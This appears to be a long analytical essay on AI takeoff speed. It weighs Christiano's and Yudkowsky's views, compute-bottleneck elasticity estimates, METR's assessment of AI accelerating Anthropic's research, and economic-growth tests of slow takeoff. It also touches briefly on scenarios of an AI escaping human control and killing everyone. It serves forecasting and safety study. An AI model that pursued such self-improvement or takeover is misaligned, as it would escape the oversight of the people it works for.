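In the basic model, money speeds up progress by buying computing power. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so with an r of 2 the first doubling takes six months instead of 12, and the whole series takes about 20 months instead of 41. The real time saved would be smaller, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Investment also brings forward the date when AI can take over the research. But it doesn't change r, so doublings would shorten or lengthen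 by the same proportion each time in a rich laboratory as in a poor one.

The core of the reply to the critics is that if r is high enough, the curve will turn sharply upwards however gradually investors increase their spending. If r is low, no amount of money alone will keep shortening the doubling times, though a steep enough rise in spending could hide the slowdown.

Burtsev reaches much the same conclusion about spending, but he adds a limit that money can't easily remove. An improvement helps later research only after someone has built it into a working successor. Suppose each improvement leads to two equally good ones in the next generation of AI, and each generation takes six months to build. The effect can double at most once every six months, however much computing power the laboratory buys. Nuclear reactors have a comparable delay, because a small fraction of their neutrons emerge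 seconds or minutes after the atom splits. This gives operators time to control a reactor only slightly above the threshold.

Davidson thought that laboratories could shorten this delay by training with less computing. If AI researchers had made software 10,000 times more efficient, a laboratory could train its next model for one month instead of three. The model would get a third of the computing, but the net improvement would still be more than 3,000 times. Many changes, such as better prompts or tools, don't require training a new model.

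Spending could affect the threshold itself in one way. Burtsev finds that a group of laboratories can be above it even when each would be below it alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains as much from the other's improvements as from its own, their combined number is 1.2. If the boom pays for more laboratories that copy from one another, it might help to start an explosion that none of them could have started alone. That joint explosion, though, would be much closer to the one Hanson had in mind in 2008 than to Yudkowsky's single project.

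The loop also affects Christiano's argument that somebody would always have built a slightly weaker system first. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, with an r of 2, the leader's software is about 31% better than its rival's when AI first takes over the leader's research. When the leader is one month from the end of the series, its software is 49 times better than its rival's. The rival's software is by then about 34 times better than the software that first took over the leader's research, so investors would still want it. Christiano is therefore right that the earlier system would be valuable, but Yudkowsky is also right that this value is a poor guide to how far ahead the later system will be.

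Davidson tried to separate the effects of money and automation in a report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he then worked. With human investment alone, his best-guess settings gave a takeoff of about 12 years, again counted from 20% automation. This fell to about five years when AI could also speed up work on software and chips, and the economy that pays for both. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold when software was already doubling about once a year.

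The same report also partly supports the gradualists. Many of the very fast takeoffs in Davidson's simulations happened because developers had been using only a small share of the world's chips on their largest training run and could quickly raise that share. Effective computing power for the largest run grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while that was possible, and by 0.4 afterwards. An early investment boom uses up some of this room for growth, which supports Christiano's point about AlphaGo. Heavy investment therefore makes a jump caused by spending less likely, but the feedback loop could still cause one.

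### The compute bottleneck

The calculations so far count only the chips that AI researchers run on, but these researchers also need chips for experiments. Davidson considered this the best objection to a software-driven explosion, though not a decisive one. Machine learning is empirical, so even a million brilliant researchers might have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers and no new computers. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop hopeless runs early and spend longer studying each result. If that lets them do far more with the same machines, economists call researchers and computers substitutes. If every new idea still needs its own large run, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for computers, and the two are complements.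 The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

With strong complements, the critics' argument from spending regains much of its strength, because research effort can grow only as fast as the computing power available for experiments. If that computing power stopped growing, each doubling of software would take 41% longer than the last, even with an r of 2. If it kept doubling every year, software would settle into a fast but steady pace of about r doublings a year. Progress would then depend on how fast companies build data centres, so the takeoff would be smooth if the buildout was.

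In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates this limit. In a standard economic formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That limit is still very high, since a year's progress would take about 12 days.

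The result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. If researchers and computers start with equal weight in the formula, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 32 times, which allows an explosion that eventually stops. At 0.5 the ceiling is only two times, so the explosion hardly starts. Epoch AI, whose version of the objection Forethought was answering, said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Estimates exist for other parts of the economy, but *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives many reasons to think AI research is more flexible, and concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power won't slow the explosion until its late stages.

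Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories behave. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories spend a larger share of their budget on computing when it gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

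They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, which have grown enormously. On this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and laboratories have spent a growing share of their budgets on them anyway, as people do with something they can't replace. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

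Each estimate is clearly on its own side of 1, so margins of error don't explain the disagreement. Whether an explosion is possible depends almost entirely on which description of research is right, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know. If the elasticity is above 1, they think an explosion is possible under roughly the same condition as in the basic model. If it is below 1, an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves, by enough that human researchers could have caused one without AI, which they find implausible.

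Their data are also weak, as they acknowledge. They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing at most of the firms. Instead, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This especially weakens the pessimistic result, because it implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

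Better software might also ease the bottleneck. If an algorithm needs half as much computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of its AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because both inputs grow together, it no longer matters much whether one can replace the other. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, where laboratories use each gain to make their best models more powerful, so experiments near the frontier need as much computing power as before. But a laboratory could spend some months reducing the computing power that existing AI needs, then train a much larger model.

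This reply works only if experiments that use little computing power can reveal the important improvements, and past advances give reason to doubt that. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that developers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest past algorithmic advances. Small versions of the same ideas couldn't simply be scaled up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as models get larger. But the same article also offers some support for the reply, noting that some forecasts used estimates of software progress that were too low and that correcting them makes an intelligence explosion look more likely.

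Davidson answers that many useful improvements come after the main training run. Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools had often improved performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and sometimes as much as using more than 20 times. Researchers could develop many of these improvements mainly by thinking. A laboratory short of chips would presumably concentrate on these, though nobody knows how far it could get before it needed a better underlying model.

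Data could be another bottleneck. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he helped fund that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Patel, a podcast host who expects superintelligence by 2030, doesn't think this means AI progress will be gradual, because most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work routinely, so an AI that can replace them could do it too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the harder case of data on how people do other jobs, and concludes that collecting it would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

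Patel expects AI researchers to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. This roughly sixfold speed-up is well within a ceiling of 30 but impossible under a ceiling of two. It would also be hard to achieve through software alone, because developers used vastly more computing power for GPT-6 than for GPT-3. The buildout's role in the explosion depends more on the elasticity than on any other uncertain number in this dispute. The data centres control the explosion throughout if the elasticity is low, but mostly determine when it starts and how fast it goes at first if the elasticity is high.

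### When AI overtakes the researchers

Christiano has a different objection. He accepts the feedback loop but thinks it will take over from human effort gradually, even if computers aren't scarce. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky to imagine that AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it took about a year, as they did. If AI's contribution grows steadily, it will be about equal to the human contribution when it passes it, so progress at that point can't be much more than twice as fast as before.

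Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI produces an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its output annually. Together they produce 1.125 units in the first year, 2 in the fourth, when AI matches the human researchers, and 9 in the seventh. Progress speeds up noticeably around the fourth year, but AI does not go from irrelevant to dominant in any single year.

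Yudkowsky didn't think AI progress could be measured this way. Christiano compared the handover to human culture overtaking biological evolution, which he thought had happened when culture became about as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory the two had been equal. He pictured a series of strange prototypes, and said he wasn't sure that "roughly as fast as the humans" would translate into his way of thinking. His complaint about measurement is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a self-improving AI would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal. The reactor analogy doesn't explain this either, because a reactor just above the threshold also starts slowly.

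Capabilities could still jump sharply if something prevented people from using the AI they had. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if developers were unable or unwilling to let AI speed up their research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. Restrictions on internal use, legal disputes or distrust could cause such a delay. AI could then surpass human researchers without replacing them, and the first laboratory to hand its research over to AI would start far above the human level. Intense competition makes this less likely, since a laboratory that refuses to use a better tool will probably fall behind one that uses it.

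Christiano's own version is still very fast. If AI research doubles in speed after 12 months, then after six, then after three, and so on, these times add up to 24 months. Within two years, each doubling would take less than a week. This is steeper than anything in the table above. In Eth and Davidson's model, the time for each doubling would halve only if improvements never got harder to find, which corresponds to an infinite r. Christiano gave this as an illustration, not a forecast, but he did expect progress of roughly this shape, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

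A curve like that has no jump, but it would take AI from human level to far beyond it in two years at most. Part of the dispute is therefore about words, since Christiano would call this growth continuous and many people living through it would call it an explosion. It also meets a common definition of fast takeoff if the economy has changed little beforehand. Christiano allowed that if takeoff was fast, it would most likely still follow this path, with AI companies making up only about 1% of the economy when it began. One percent of world output is now more than $1 trillion, which is above what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, so a boom of the present size is compatible with that scenario.

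The rest of the dispute is about the year or so before the crossover. On Christiano's account, AI should already be making research noticeably faster while people still do most of it, and the speed-up should grow with each generation of models. The prototypes Yudkowsky describes could skip most of that stage. Nobody can tell from data-centre budgets which is happening, but laboratories can compare how quickly their researchers work with and without AI.

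## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI's contribution to the research seems to be a large part of the reason. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun. But Anthropic also had much more money and computing power than in earlier years, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI doing research and how much from these added resources.

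### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

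According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They mainly measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR settled on an estimate of "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

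The result depends heavily on how the analyst handles the data. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. One such choice is where the new trend begins. In spring 2026, Anthropic's figures showed a speed-up of 1.9 times if the break came at its model Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it came at Opus 4.6. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

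Much of the acceleration is also hidden from the public. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This would help explain why Epoch AI's public index still looks like a straight line.

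Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed. He thinks METR has a stronger case than the public figures show. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

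*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a similar acceleration, 1.97, from one of the private indicators.

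Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models of mid-July, was more cautious. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

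### How much of the acceleration is AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident bigger training runs don't explain the result, because training compute did not grow fast enough. Bigger runs would be the simplest way for the boom to produce such a result, since more computing power usually makes a model better even without new ideas. Hiring doesn't look like the explanation either, since Cotra says the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate.

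Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the chips researchers use for experiments account for a large share of what METR credits to AI. If AI lets each researcher test many more ideas, a sensible company will give its researchers many more chips to test them on. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" means computing power for research. If AI makes the research staff K times as productive and the company also gives them K times the computing power, progress becomes K times as fast, and labour supplies 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms). Taking 55% of the 80% that METR credits to AI reduces AI's share to 44%.

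Under the same formula, the causes are hard to separate because different combinations of AI assistance and computing power would produce identical benchmark scores. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. AI must have made research labour about 5.3 times as productive if experiments got no extra computing power, but only 2.5 times as productive if computing power rose in step with labour.

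Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. But a company with customers waiting gives up a lot of revenue when it moves chips from serving them to running experiments, so Anthropic may have increased its experiments by much less than the formula suggests. In that case, AI deserves more of the credit for the acceleration. It is also fair to credit AI for the extra chips, since AI made them worth having. For the dispute about takeoff, however, it matters more whether the acceleration would continue if computing power stopped growing, and a large part of it would not if Tadepalli is right.

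Cotra gives a much higher estimate of AI's effect on researchers, tentatively concluding that it has made their labour about ten times as productive. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so for them alone to double the overall pace, they would have to arrive more than twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused all of the speedup. She assumes that labour and experiment computing matter equally, which means that labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, she raises the estimate because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

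Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the figure she calculated. But her calculation assumes that the computing power used for experiments has not grown unusually fast. If it has, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough for the same doubling of progress, and the match with the staff's reports would be partly coincidence.

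An AI boom and automated AI research also tend to arrive together, because each helps pay for the other. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in the part of 2026 he covered. Revenue pays for more computing power, which helps make better models, which bring in more revenue. Better AI therefore speeds up research both by doing some of it and by bringing in money to fund it. When a company's agents, chips and sales all grow in the same year, an outsider who sees only its overall rate of progress can't easily tell how much each contributed.

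New methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence on three of them that progress had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A change of method could therefore produce an acceleration without AI contributing to the research. This explains METR's result less convincingly, because METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes the arrival of reasoning models.

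### What researchers say about their own work

Most other evidence from inside laboratories measures how much help people think they get from AI, or how much they produce with it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

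Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase a researcher's total output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which Anthropic's own warning gives reason to doubt.

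METR (2026) also surveyed people about the effect of AI tools on their work. The median estimates were that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Speed probably rises more than value because people spend some of the saved time on things that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave several tentative reasons to suspect the answers were too high.

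These numbers describe an earlier stage of the process than METR's doubling, though the two are easy to confuse. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an example where AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

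Anthropic has started to publish a different sort of figure, the share of its AI R&D work that it says Claude "leads". The first result, reported in September, was 26 percent (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this measure along with others that cover human oversight of AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Claude's share could rise without research going any faster, for instance if people handed over tasks that were never holding them up. It is much more useful next to the figures on computing power, since an outsider could then see whether experiments had grown along with automation.

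### How much agents do and how well

In September, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This ratio measures how much AI the researchers use and is little evidence of what they get from it.

AI labour also runs on chips, so part of the buildout's spending pays for the agents themselves. Even if we could measure AI's contribution perfectly, it would not be separate from spending.

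Tests of agents working alone exclude the effect of extra staff, but they don't measure how much faster a laboratory becomes when agents and people work together. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on two case studies. It accepts that agents can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that the benchmarks cited in discussions of self-improvement cover only narrow tasks of that kind.

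Larger budgets seem to help people more than AI agents. The Decoder describes a METR measure that combines the costs of AI use, experiment computing and human time into one figure. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. In earlier METR tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew.

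All of this is consistent with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. People there can supply the ideas and judgement while agents write the code, run the experiments and watch for faults. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5, which is probably better than assigning AI a single level of ability. A laboratory can get much faster while several of those tasks still depend on people, but those tasks will increasingly limit its pace. Open-ended research seems to be one of them.

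### A comparison that would separate them

The usual way to measure AI's effect is to let some people use it, forbid it to others and compare their work. METR began a trial like this with software developers in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who stayed away were probably the ones who would have gained most from AI, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered.

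METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had the same task and the same human hours, so neither hiring nor a growing company can explain the difference. But the study was only a pilot, with a single engineering task whose result is easy to measure. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

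A laboratory could extend this design to settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli. It would randomly assign each research team an older or a newer model, and either its normal experiment budget or double that, then give the teams several months to reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the newer model helped about equally on both budgets, AI labour would be driving most of the progress. If it helped much more on the doubled budget, computing power would be the bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments on this question, but this one would be expensive, and a company racing its rivals has little reason to keep its best model from half its teams.

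Even without a trial, outsiders could learn something from published accounts. If Anthropic's research computing power grew no faster in 2026 than in earlier years while its models improved twice as fast, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong. If computing power grew several times faster, METR's 80% would be too high as a measure of what AI labour did alone.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

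Cotra calls METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside forecasters, including those behind *AI 2027*, had expected. Mowshowitz estimates that the current pace is several months ahead of that scenario. Both rely on METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

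A year at double speed doesn't show that AI's speedup of AI research will keep growing. Cotra reasons that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to become steadily more helpful just to maintain double speed. For the pace to keep rising, AI's help would have to grow even faster. One measured acceleration, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can't show whether the next will arrive faster or slower. Readers can't check the part of the evidence that concerns bottlenecks.

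The size of the speedup surprised people who expected automation to accelerate research only a little at first. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. But the order of events is much closer to Christiano's account than to Yudkowsky's. AI made research noticeably faster when Claude was leading only about a quarter of it, long before any model could replace the people who come up with the ideas. If a strange prototype skips this stage of partial automation, it will have to overtake laboratories already working at twice their old speed.

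## Whether the economy must surge before a jump

Christiano expected people to invest heavily in AI, and he also expected AI to make the world economy grow several times faster than usual for some years before anyone built a superintelligence. The second claim is much stronger, and a spending boom doesn't establish it.

### The four-year test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, a normal rate for the world economy, it takes about 23 years. In his 2018 essay, Christiano added that output should likewise double over eight years before it doubles over two, which means a period of 9% annual growth before one of 41%. He thought that merely very powerful AI might produce growth of 50% a year, and that it would probably arrive a few years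 before AI that could produce 100%.

Gradual progress in AI does not guarantee any of this. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post about the test, points out that AI's output could grow steadily for years and still be too small to affect total output until just before AI transformed everything. In the comments, the test's author, evidently Christiano, answered with a simple model. Suppose AI and people can do the same work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces, and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing almost nothing, so total output roughly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output brings the increase to slightly more than a doubling.

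If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about half as much as people do. With human output growing at 3% a year, total output has then risen by only about two-thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The boundary is therefore around a tripling every year. By Todd's figures, the revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7 times in 2025, which is above that boundary. But revenue is a rough stand-in for output, and companies rarely keep growing that fast once they are large.

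The same commenter had raised his probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that was for worlds close to the boundary, with less than 10% for anything much more sudden. His main reason for thinking the real takeoff might be slower than in the model was that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI would start to raise output earlier. The person he was arguing with thought this effect was small enough to ignore. The commenter also thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before it transformed the world. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

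### Why output might stay near its trend

Yudkowsky rejected this picture in his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, writing "My mainline view is that growth stays at 5%/year" until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the first one-year doubling of output, and in that case he thought there were far more than enough reasons to expect no four-year doubling before it.

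Some of those reasons concern rules and slow adoption, which Yudkowsky also cited when he doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that finished the design in an hour would change very little. He thought that rich countries could raise output enormously if they opened their borders and let people build houses, but that they choose not to. He expected the laws that stop people from building houses to stop AIs too. Flawless machine translation would remove only one of the barriers to trade and migration. Bitcoin got past the regulators, but he noted that its soaring value, like Tesla's, had little effect on the supply of houses or steel.

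Christiano thought that at least some jurisdictions would let people use AI to build factories and chips. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and said that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". Christiano has the stronger argument about AI's own supplies, since governments compete to attract chip factories. But he did not expect even a huge boom to lift every industry. He thought steel production would stay flat or possibly fall while new manufacturing capacity went into computers.

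Christiano argued that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so there should be a period in between when deployment takes an intermediate time. Yudkowsky answered that much of the delay comes from regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption, and that these barriers would hold until an AI ignored them. He also made a separate objection about the technology itself. He asked what kind of AI could meet the test, which requires an AI general enough to spread through the economy and double it, yet not general enough to build a better AI, and requires that nobody else build a more capable one during those four years. This objection seems to me to deserve more weight than his examples of bad rules, because four years is a long time in a field where the best model changes every few weeks.

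### A bet that only one side could collect

Late in the 2021 conversation, Christiano suggested the simpler test of whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI ended the world. He thought such growth was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach unless somebody used an advanced language model to flood Twitter with persuasive messages in favour of building houses. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, and he wondered whether 10% was far enough above normal variation. Christiano found that growth had been 3% to 4% a year since 2010 and 5.5% in 2006–2007.

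Christiano and Yudkowsky did not agree on terms for a bet. Christiano would win as soon as economic growth reached 10%, but Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended first, and then nobody could pay him or recognize that he had been right. Christiano told him, "But you don't get to win until doom." Yudkowsky said there would be some tiny value in having Christiano declare him right six months before the end, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

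Christiano and Yudkowsky could have solved the payment problem in their bet by having Christiano pay his stake at the start and Yudkowsky repay a larger sum if growth ever reached 10%. But a year of ordinary growth would still not show who was right, because it fits both views as long as Christiano expects the surge later. Yudkowsky said that his model did not rule out 10% growth from AI, though he would accept it as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true.

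### Output in late 2026

World output is growing at about 3% a year, less than a sixth of the rate the test requires. Even in the United States, where most of the AI money is being spent, the effect on output is small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if all of that had come in one year, it would have added little more than half a percentage point to growth.

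The buildout's direct effect on US GDP is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP. They do count as output in the countries that make the chips, so more of the spending should show up in world output. But *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports a projection of more than $800 billion in capital spending by five large technology firms in 2026, which is less than 1% of world output. No plausible amount of construction could by itself double the world economy in four years, so AI would have to do it by making other work more productive.

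Furman's account also lends some support to Yudkowsky's remark that world GDP "wants to stay on a track". The American economy was already close to full employment when the boom began. Extra demand from data centres pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing, so the spending boom doesn't raise total output much. These constraints would not hold back a real increase in what each worker can produce. Furman left productivity gains out of his estimate. He believes AI has started to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

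Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based on work mostly finished in June. They judged that AI had so far had a small effect on productivity growth, and that the recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. Effects on jobs were small and mixed. AI use was growing rapidly, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. Prices had risen for memory chips and other things that data centres need, a mild version of the bidding war that Christiano expected.

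This evidence supports Yudkowsky's point about slow adoption better than his point about regulation. Few rules prevent an ordinary firm from using a chatbot or coding assistant, but most firms still don't use them much.

Other economists expect the lag to last. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. Several people in the industry disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10% to 15%, and Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% or more. At 5%, output takes about 14 years to double. If the whole world grew at that rate, Christiano's test would not settle the question, because neither doubling would happen.

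So far, spending has followed Christiano's forecast, while output has stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected. The output figures are only weak evidence against Christiano, because the comments on his test put the most likely date for transformative AI in the 2030s. The figures would be much stronger evidence if superintelligence arrived before output rose.

### The arithmetic of dates

A four-year doubling that starts in January 2027 can finish before the end of 2030 only if output grows by well over 19% a year. The four years can include some that have already passed, but each year of ordinary growth, assumed to be 3% in the table, raises the growth needed in the others.

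| Ordinary years among the four | Growth needed in each remaining year |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One | 25% |
| Two | 37% |
| Three | 83% |

Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and world output doubles during 2029. The last four-year period that could meet the test is 2025 to 2028, and growth was ordinary in the first two of those years. Output would therefore have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling came in 2028 instead, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027. Neither is believable when most firms barely use AI. The takeoff would therefore be fast by the 2018 definition, even after an investment boom of the kind Christiano predicted.

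This assumes that output doubles soon after superintelligence appears. If building factories and power stations and getting permits took several more years, growth could pass through 19% on the way up, and the takeoff would count as slow even though capability jumped before any surge. The test measures the economy, so it tracks capability only if the two move together. They might not, because Davidson expects in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that AI will automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. The work that matters most for takeoff could then be finished while most other work had hardly changed.

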